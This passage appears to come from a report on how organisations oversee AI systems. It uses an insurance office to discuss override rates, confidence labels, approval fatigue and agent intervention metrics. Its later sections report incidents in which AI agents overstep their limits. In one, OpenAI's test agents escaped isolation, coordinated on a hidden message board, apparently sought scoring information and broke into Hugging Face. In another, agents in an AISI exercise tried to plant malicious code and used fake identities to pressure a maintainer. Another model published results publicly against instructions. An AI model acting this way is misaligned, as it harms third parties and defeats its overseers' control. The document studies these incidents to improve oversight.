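The change also distorts the office-wide override rate. Suppose assessors had been reversing 60 of these 3,000 recommendations. The remaining 7,000 claims have 1,140 overrides, so the rate rises from 12% to 16.3%. That is above the upper limit on the weekly chart described earlier, although nobody's behaviour has changed. The office needs a new reference value from the day the permission changes.

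Once the system is allowed to pay a class of claims without an assessor, random audits are the main evidence of how well it handles them, so managers should make the audits a condition of that permission. If auditors fall behind and check only 20 payments in a quarter, the evidence shrinks, just as it does when the system changes. The software could enforce the condition by sending the claims back to assessors when the weighted total of clean audits drops below 300.

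### Feedback on where the system fails

Most of the office's claims will still go through an assessor, so managers also have to influence how assessors use the recommendations. One way is to show assessors where the system tends to be wrong.

People can learn when an AI system is likely to be wrong if they see results and the errors follow a simple pattern. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, had online workers play a game in which an AI labelled objects as defective or not and was right 80% of the time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right label, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they paid for an answer that was sure to be right. Always accepting the label therefore earned nothing on average, so players could make money only by learning which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares. They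 learned this more easily when the pattern involved fewer features and the errors weren't random.

Feedback on single decisions often doesn't change people's estimates of how reliable an AI is. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 decisions, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the estimate didn't change. On average, estimates changed about half as much as a statistical benchmark implied, but when they did change, they changed by nearly as much as the benchmark implied.

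Some people never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy in all 30 decisions. Their average error was roughly 30 percentage points. The others started with about the same error but reduced it to 21 points. People who kept the same estimate might still have changed their minds slightly, because people round their answers. Biswas and colleagues suggest testing cumulative summaries of performance. The office could easily produce one as a monthly sheet giving the system's accuracy and the assessors' override accuracy for each kind of claim.

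*The Confidence Equation*, a Journal of Management Studies summary, reports more encouraging results from its authors' own six studies of credit rating. Across 30 rounds in three sessions, participants made an estimate, saw the AI's advice and later learned how accurate both had been. Their first estimates moved towards the AI's and their accuracy improved, but most still favoured their own first impression. The summary gives no effect sizes, so it isn't clear how much an employer would gain.

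*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) cites an experiment by Lu and Yin in which people who knew little about an AI's accuracy decided how far to rely on it largely by how often it agreed with them. An assessor who misunderstands the damp exclusion would then put most trust in a system that misunderstands it in the same way.

### Warnings and confidence labels

A warning on the screen is quick to add but may do very little. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot designed to detect when a user trusts it too much. Fifteen people, five each on hiring, financial and legal tasks, completed 144 steps with it. A hidden researcher introduced faults and sometimes made the chatbot correct or explain itself. When the software's estimate of the user's trust was too high compared with a score for the system, it displayed a fixed reminder to verify the output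 carefully because the system can make mistakes.

On 26 of these over-trust steps, users got only the warning, and the trust estimate didn't change on 21 of them. Across all levels of trust, a correction or explanation accompanied the warning on 21 steps. The estimate rose on 14 of these, fell on 5 and didn't change on 2, so the extra information usually made people trust the chatbot more.

This is weak evidence that warnings fail. About 85% of the trust estimate came from whether users accepted the outputs and 15% from their ratings, so the estimate might not change if a user heeded the warning, checked the output and accepted it because it was correct. There was no comparison group without warnings, and the researcher chose when to intervene. The researcher also judged how serious each fault was, so some cases may have been wrongly labelled "over-trust".

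The chatbot's thresholds were also so tight that they triggered a message on 103 of the 144 steps, and users may well have stopped reading. Its score started from a general benchmark that had little to do with the tasks, so every session began with the user rated as trusting the software too little. An insurance office would do better with rare, specific warnings, such as "The system misread dates on 4 of the last 20 hail claims. Check the invoice." The office could easily test whether assessors act on such warnings by seeding errors.

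Confidence labels give a different signal for each case, but they help only if they are accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. On eight puzzles, the confidence label was high when the advice was right and low when the advice was wrong. On seven, the labels were reversed, and on five the label was "medium".

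| | Label matched the advice | Label was the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Index of following wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Index of rejecting right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Real systems can't provide labels as accurate as those in the left column. A high label in the matched condition was always right, whereas even a well-calibrated system is wrong on one in ten of the recommendations it makes with 90% confidence. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. The direction of the result is still believable, and the danger for an office is that people tend to reject good advice when its label shows too little confidence.

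Asking assessors whether they like the confidence labels won't reveal whether the labels are accurate. Participants rated advice as much more useful when the AI sounded confident (2.48 against 1.87 out of 4), but only slightly more useful when the label matched the advice (2.21 against 2.09). Before displaying the labels, the office should compare stated confidence with its audit results for each kind of claim. Even accurate labels may not be enough. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* also cites an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores improved trust calibration but not performance.

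### Practice with a system that fails

Assessors might learn to catch errors by practising on them. A chess experiment, reanalysed in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026), gives a rough idea of how fast this happens when nobody tells people that the advice has become less reliable. One group of players received advice that was right 80% of the time for 20 decisions and 20% of the time for the last ten. The share of good final moves fell from 69.6% just before the change to 20.8% in the first five decisions after it, then rose to 32.8% in the next five, recovering only about a quarter of the loss. The moves players chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable decline.

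Practice can also teach people to distrust all of an AI's advice. In another of the studies, 244 people each made 24 judgements about art, and the AI was wrong on five. Seeing the wrong advice cut their accuracy on those five from 51% to 34%. The people who best resisted it tended to do worse on the 19 cases where the AI was right. In a similar dermatology study of 223 participants with an average of 15.5 years' experience, wrong advice lowered accuracy only from 51% to 44%, but the participants also accepted fewer useful corrections.

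None of these studies compares practice on the system's failures with ordinary training. Like a set of seeded cases, a practice set for the office should include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones.

### Updates that move the errors

A more accurate version of a system can make the combined results of staff and system worse. In the game by Bansal and colleagues, the AI improved from 80% to 85% accuracy halfway through 150 rounds. Some players got a new version that made no errors the old one hadn't made, and their results improved. Others got a version that made new kinds of error, and they did worse than players whose AI had not improved at all, because they had to learn again when to trust it.

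The paper's compatibility score measures this risk:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right.

Suppose the office's old version is right on 9,000 of 10,000 claims and the new version on 9,200. The new version fixes 500 old errors but makes 300 new ones, so it is still right on 8,700 of the 9,000 claims the old version got right, a compatibility of 96.7%. If assessors catch 70% of the familiar errors but only 20% of the new ones, they miss 150 of the 500 remaining old errors and 240 of the 300 new ones. That makes 390 missed errors, up from 300 with the old version, even though the new version is more accurate.

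Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors during training. Bansal and colleagues found that a model could be made somewhat compatible with its previous version with little loss of accuracy, but that a high level of compatibility could require a substantial loss. They also showed that retraining doesn't automatically produce compatibility. When they retrained a simple model of hospital deaths on more data, it performed better overall but kept only 40% of the old version's correct answers.

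*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes the same drop and recovery after an update, and argues that recovery takes longer when users can't see how the system's reasoning has changed. Users may not notice that an update has made a system worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports that Zhang and colleagues found people often keep trusting a system after such an update. When the office tests a new version, it should therefore show assessors examples of the new errors before they start using it.

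### Trust after a visible error

An obvious mistake can lower trust more than a success raises it. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people's trust in a robot rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after it delivered something correctly, then fell to 57.0 after a failure. Willingness to let it try again fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after two.

How far trust recovers after a failure may depend on what people are told. *When Robots Say No* (2025) had a robot break the trust of 38 participants partway through the study. By the end, trust had nearly returned to its earlier level among those who got an explanation (7.89), but had reached only 6.21 among the others. Just telling users about an update may also help, as it did after failures in work by Pareek and colleagues cited in *Assessing Policy Updates*.

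Early errors may have a longer effect. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people sort simulated security alerts with an AI tool. Those who received misleading advice early kept overriding the tool even after it improved, while others accepted more and more of its advice. In describing the participants, Malamas and Koutras don't give their number. They also write that everyone saw the same sequence of alerts, so it is unclear how only some participants encountered errors early.

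In other experiments, people reacted too little to errors. The chess players kept following bad advice, and the trust estimate in the study by Ding and colleagues didn't change after 16 of 25 deliberate faults. A likely explanation is that people react strongly to failures they can see and hardly at all to ones they can't. It is easy to see when a robot drops a parcel, but a wrong paragraph in a legal summary looks much like a right one.

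*Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that a fall in reported trust doesn't consistently lead to a matching fall in reliance. After an embarrassing error, the office should therefore check overrides and audit results before it tries to reassure anyone. If the fault is still there, assessors are right to trust the system less. If the vendor has fixed it, they need to know which claims it affected, what changed and how the system has performed on similar claims since.

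### Train the assessors or change the work?

These experiments give weaker support for training. Liu also reanalysed a study of 249 people solving logic problems, some of whom took a tutorial. Among those who had misjudged their own performance, the tutorial cut the average error in self-assessment from 1.67 to 1.14. But it did not clearly improve accuracy on problems where the AI gave wrong advice, which changed by −1.4 percentage points (range −8.9 to +6.0).

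Changing how staff work with the advice looks more promising. Liu cites an experiment by Nair and colleagues in which misleading advice did less damage when people had to ask for it, and one by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think before they saw advice reduced over-reliance. Noti and Chen, cited in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, improved results by choosing when to show the AI's opinion. Such changes can also make people miss good advice, so the office also has to measure how accurately staff decide when the AI's recommendation is right.

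These measures also take staff time. In the later quarter, assessors handled 2,000 solar panel claims and caught 22% of the system's 800 errors. Hiding each recommendation until the assessor has decided would add about 11 minutes a claim, or £9,200 a quarter. If each wrong decision costs £100, this would pay for itself if the catch rate rose to about 33%. A one-day course for all twenty assessors would cost £3,500 in working time and pay for itself by preventing only 35 errors. The course is worth trying despite the weak evidence, preferably with a random half of the assessors first.

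To find out which remedy suits the problem, managers can give assessors a batch of solar panel claims, tell them that some recommendations are wrong, and allow plenty of time. If the assessors find the errors, they already have the knowledge, and the screen or the workload is stopping them from using it. If they don't, they need training or a specialist.

### Losing the skill to check

An assessor who never decides a windscreen claim may eventually be unable to tell a good one from a bad one. The colonoscopy study described earlier supports this concern, because doctors found fewer growths when working without AI after it had been introduced, although the study couldn't prove the cause. In the chess experiment, the quality of players' unaided moves stayed stable over thirty decisions, but skills could still fade over a year.

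Working with AI can also improve people's judgement. In the credit-rating studies, participants' first estimates moved closer to the AI's as they gained experience. But they made their own estimate each time and then learned how accurate it was. An assessor who only clicks "accept" does neither, so may not improve in the same way.

Loss of skill matters most when managers need to limit what the system may decide. The plan to return windscreen claims to assessors after one error assumes that they can still catch the next error. Auditors also need to keep their skills, because the evidence for letting the system act alone depends on their judgement.

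To maintain assessors' skill, the office could give them a random 300 of the 3,000 windscreen claims each quarter without showing them the system's recommendation. Each of the twenty assessors would review 15 claims, and the work would take about 75 hours in total, more than a third of the time saved. It would replace some auditing, because auditors could start with the claims where the assessor and the system disagree and add a random sample of the rest. Nobody knows whether 15 claims a quarter is enough practice, but comparing the assessors' answers with the auditors' each quarter would show whether the assessors were becoming less accurate.

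## Approvals, interruptions and incidents when the system is an AI agent

So far, the insurance office's system has given one recommendation per claim, which an assessor accepts or reverses. An AI agent is a system that can act through software tools. An agent handling a storm claim might read the file, email the claimant for photographs, book a surveyor, work out the amount, pay it and send the letter. The assessor then has no single decision to override, and may approve each step, edit the letter, interrupt the agent, take over the claim or never look at it.

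Errors can build up over a chain of actions. If each step is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, an agent gets all 20 steps of a task right only 82% of the time. Auditors who check single actions would find an error rate of about 1%, even though nearly one task in five contains a mistake.

Checking steps one at a time can also miss a fault in how they fit together. Suppose the agent pays a roofer's invoice for £400, then receives a corrected invoice for £430 and pays that in full too. An assessor who approved each payment separately would see a genuine invoice both times. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, when safeguards judge one action at a time, every step can look acceptable although nobody would have approved the result.

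Oversight also depends on when people learn of a mistake. According to Gaube and colleagues, people can intervene only if they understand that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. An assessor who reads a clear summary the morning after the agent has paid may understand the mistake but can't stop the payment.

### Five outcomes for delegated work

*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026), a paper on measuring how organisations take up AI, proposes recording each piece of work that people give an agent under one of five outcomes.

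| Outcome | At the insurance office |
|---|---|
| Completed without review | The agent pays the claim and nobody opens the file |
| Reviewed and accepted | An assessor reads the proposed settlement and approves it |
| Overridden | An assessor discards the settlement and works out another |
| Escalated | The agent passes a suspected fraud to a specialist, as its rules require |
| Abandoned | The work stops halfway |

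Whether an outcome is acceptable depends on what the office has permitted. If an assessor is supposed to approve every settlement, a claim completed without review means that someone or something bypassed the check. If the agent is allowed to settle small windscreen claims alone, completing one without review is intended.

The list has no obvious place for edits. An assessor who changes a settlement from £2,000 to £2,100 and then approves it has neither simply accepted nor overridden the agent's work. The office would probably want to add a sixth outcome, "accepted after changes", and to record the size of the change.

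Young then describes four patterns that these records could reveal.

| Pattern in the records | Young's interpretation |
|---|---|
| People keep using the agent but override its good work | They don't trust it |
| The agent escalates every task that isn't trivial | Its permissions are too narrow |
| Most work finishes without review, and people start fewer tasks themselves | Delegation has succeeded |
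| Most work finishes without review, and people review less and less | Nobody is examining the work |

Young calls all four "failure signatures", but in successful delegation only his existing measure fails, because the delegation would show up as declining use. Successful delegation can also be hard to distinguish from work that nobody examines, since in both cases the agent finishes most tasks and people do less. As with a falling override rate, only an audit of the work would show which is happening.

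Young did not implement or test these patterns. Many systems don't record the link between an agent's output and a person's later action, so they can't identify overrides. He also found no published figures showing what is normal. Vendors of customer-service agents claim that their products resolve about 40% to 85% of cases without a person, but they define "resolved" differently. A simulation would only have tested whether Young's software could recover numbers he had invented.

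### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Its samples include 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

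Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and intervene when necessary. New users have less need to interrupt because they can refuse an action before it happens. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks. They are also an unusual group, because the comparison covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had presumably stopped using it long before they reached 750 sessions.

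Users can interrupt an agent for reasons other than objecting to its judgement. In about 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help.

Among customers' agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. People may therefore be checking less often on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot. Both percentages are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as involving a human when they did not.

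A company can see from its own product data how users' habits change across entire sessions, which outsiders can't observe. But privacy restrictions kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the records, and the figures don't show whether users were right to approve. Code is also easier to test than an insurance settlement, so assessors might be wise to give up approvals more slowly. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it uses the study to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action, which would make its own product slower to use.

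### What a 97% approval rate can hide

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default on several Claude Code plans, replacing most requests for approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many were clicking without reading. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls this "approval fatigue".

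A high approval rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate, because most of the commands were probably safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, reviewers who caught every dangerous command would have a refusal rate only 0.1 percentage points higher than reviewers who caught none. The approval rate would be about 97% in both cases.

A planted error is much more informative. Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

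The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers might do better on real projects. Anthropic also doesn't say how many safe commands the check would have blocked in this test. Still, the decline during a session is a good reason to limit how many approval requests the office gives one assessor.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of them had probably changed their minds rather than found a fault in the plan. Even so, an assessor is more likely to think about a whole plan, such as "pay for the roof, reject the carpet and close the claim", than about the fifteenth request to open a document. The office could have the agent ask for approval of the plan and of each payment, but let it open documents without asking.

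Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The comparison across all sessions could be different, because it also depends on how often each kind of session was flagged. If sessions with the automatic check were flagged three times as often, their overall rate would be slightly higher than that of sessions with manual approval.

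### Rates per task, per action and per hour

The office could count every edit, interruption and takeover as an intervention, but it then has to choose what to divide the total by. Suppose it introduces an agent for simple storm claims and, a month later, gives the agent longer tasks and a faster version of the software.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actions | 10,000 | 40,000 |
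| Hours of agent work | 100 | 200 |
| Interventions | 100 | 200 |
| Interventions per 100 tasks | 10 | 20 |
| Interventions per 1,000 actions | 10 | 5 |
| Interventions per hour | 1 | 1 |

A manager could report that interventions had doubled, halved or stayed the same. All three would be correct.

The rate per task is closest to what claimants experience, since each has one claim. The rate per hour helps the office decide how many agents one assessor can supervise. The rate per action falls whenever an agent takes more small steps, such as opening documents, so the office should count consequential actions like payments separately.

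Published figures on how often people interrupt AI agents can appear to conflict because they are measured differently. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Among the public, more experienced users interrupted a larger share of turns. The staff figure tracks one company's employees over time and counts by session, while the public figure compares users with different experience and counts by turn.

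The office should calculate the approval rate by dividing approvals by the number of requests that people saw. If it stops requiring approval for routine actions, the rate will fall even though nobody has become stricter, just as the override rate rose when the system began paying some windscreen claims on its own. The office should also report the share of tasks that nobody looked at, because none of these rates measures whether that work was right.

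### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents had fewer safeguards than its public products, but were supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they communicated through an unauthorised message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

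Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which both study the risks of advanced AI, examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information on how the test would be scored.

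An incident register could count the Hugging Face breach as one intrusion, as 700 participating agents, or as the 41 servers on which, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents ran their own code. An earlier record without incidents would have predicted any of these numbers poorly. After 30,000 runs without an incident, the rule of three would put the rate below 1 in 10,000, or about three agents in the next 30,000. But that rule assumes independent events, and these agents passed information and requests to one another.

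Several warnings came before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident |
| By 8 July | OpenAI had repaired the affected service and resumed evaluations, and agents set up a new message board |
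| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the agents and then to their part in the attack |

The published timeline shows no harm to another company as of 5 July, so a count of serious incidents would have been reassuring then. The near misses were much more informative, but word of them didn't reach the right people. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board, although colleagues had seen an agent using one in May.

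OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It is harder to judge how obvious they were at the time without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Still, pausing one evaluation for a day would have been a minor disruption compared with what followed.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities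 to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, but the rate per action would be far lower. If each run had involved 500 actions, to take an illustrative number, 19 would be about 1 in 3,200. Neither figure shows that most of the 19 belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. Someone deciding whether to trust these agents would learn more from reading that run than from either figure.

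The rates also differ by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 2, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are hard to compare because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, so the 21% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave at an insurance office with its usual filters on.

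The exercise had become more dangerous as models became more capable, even though its rules hadn't changed. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough.

### Withdrawing and restoring trust

Both organisations restricted the agents as soon as they recognised the problem, without waiting to measure how often it occurred. OpenAI had done the same earlier, after a model built for long tasks took unwanted actions during limited internal use. For example, the model published results on a public site despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel.

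| Case | Immediate restriction | Changes made or announced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Paused internal access | Tests based on the failures, monitoring of whole sequences of actions, more control for users |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Stopped active runs, quarantined the main model and delayed some training | Stronger isolation, less network access, more monitoring |
| AISI's exercise | Ended all runs and disabled internal access to the most capable models | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |

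OpenAI restored limited access to the long-running model after replaying a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. The test is sensible because it targets the known failure, but the evidence is limited because OpenAI assessed its own safeguards and a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour. On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention since it had restored access several weeks earlier, though this covered only one model's internal use. The same day, its investigators connected agents in its cybersecurity evaluations to the Hugging Face attack.

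The restart after the July outage went much worse. OpenAI had repaired the damage it knew about by removing exposed credentials and rebuilding the service, but it did not yet understand why the agents were communicating, and by 8 July they were doing so again. Similarly, if an agent at the insurance office sends the same payment twice, someone has to find out why and test the fix on that case, as well as recover the money and restart the software. The usual evidence rules for wider permission still apply.

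After the attack, OpenAI promised to isolate risky projects and alert staff to problems within 30 minutes, in addition to making repairs, according to CyberScoop. It also slowed some development, partly because of the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason, early evidence that its then unreleased model Astra might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

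Outsiders can't yet judge whether these changes are enough. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. METR did not check that report, and its own investigation did not cover the warnings from training or the planned remedies. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long records. They gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information, though they say they noted any important removals. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether a developer's remedies address the causes.

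### Would approval data have given a warning?

Watching the approval rate probably would not have helped in either incident. The accounts of both describe agents working on their own, with nobody approving individual steps, so there would have been no rate to watch. Requests for approval might have stopped some actions. But if staff had been as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, they would have approved most of the dangerous actions, and the approval rate would have stayed high.

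Interruption rates would have had the same gap, because people interrupt work they are watching. AISI discovered the problem only when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving its systems, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. It then stopped every run within about an hour.

A record of tasks that agents couldn't finish might have been more useful, because difficult tasks are a good place to look for misconduct, even though they don't always lead to it. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. AISI likewise found that faulty instructions had made some of its tasks appear impossible within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

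The insurance office could use this with an ordinary agent. If a repairer has gone out of business, the agent may be unable to get the invoice its instructions require. It should be able to hand the claim to an assessor, and the office should count that as an acceptable outcome. Each week, someone could read the complete records of the ten longest-running tasks and ten others drawn at random, including claims that ended with the right payment. The payment record alone would not show, for example, that an agent had reached the right amount by emailing the claimant's neighbours.
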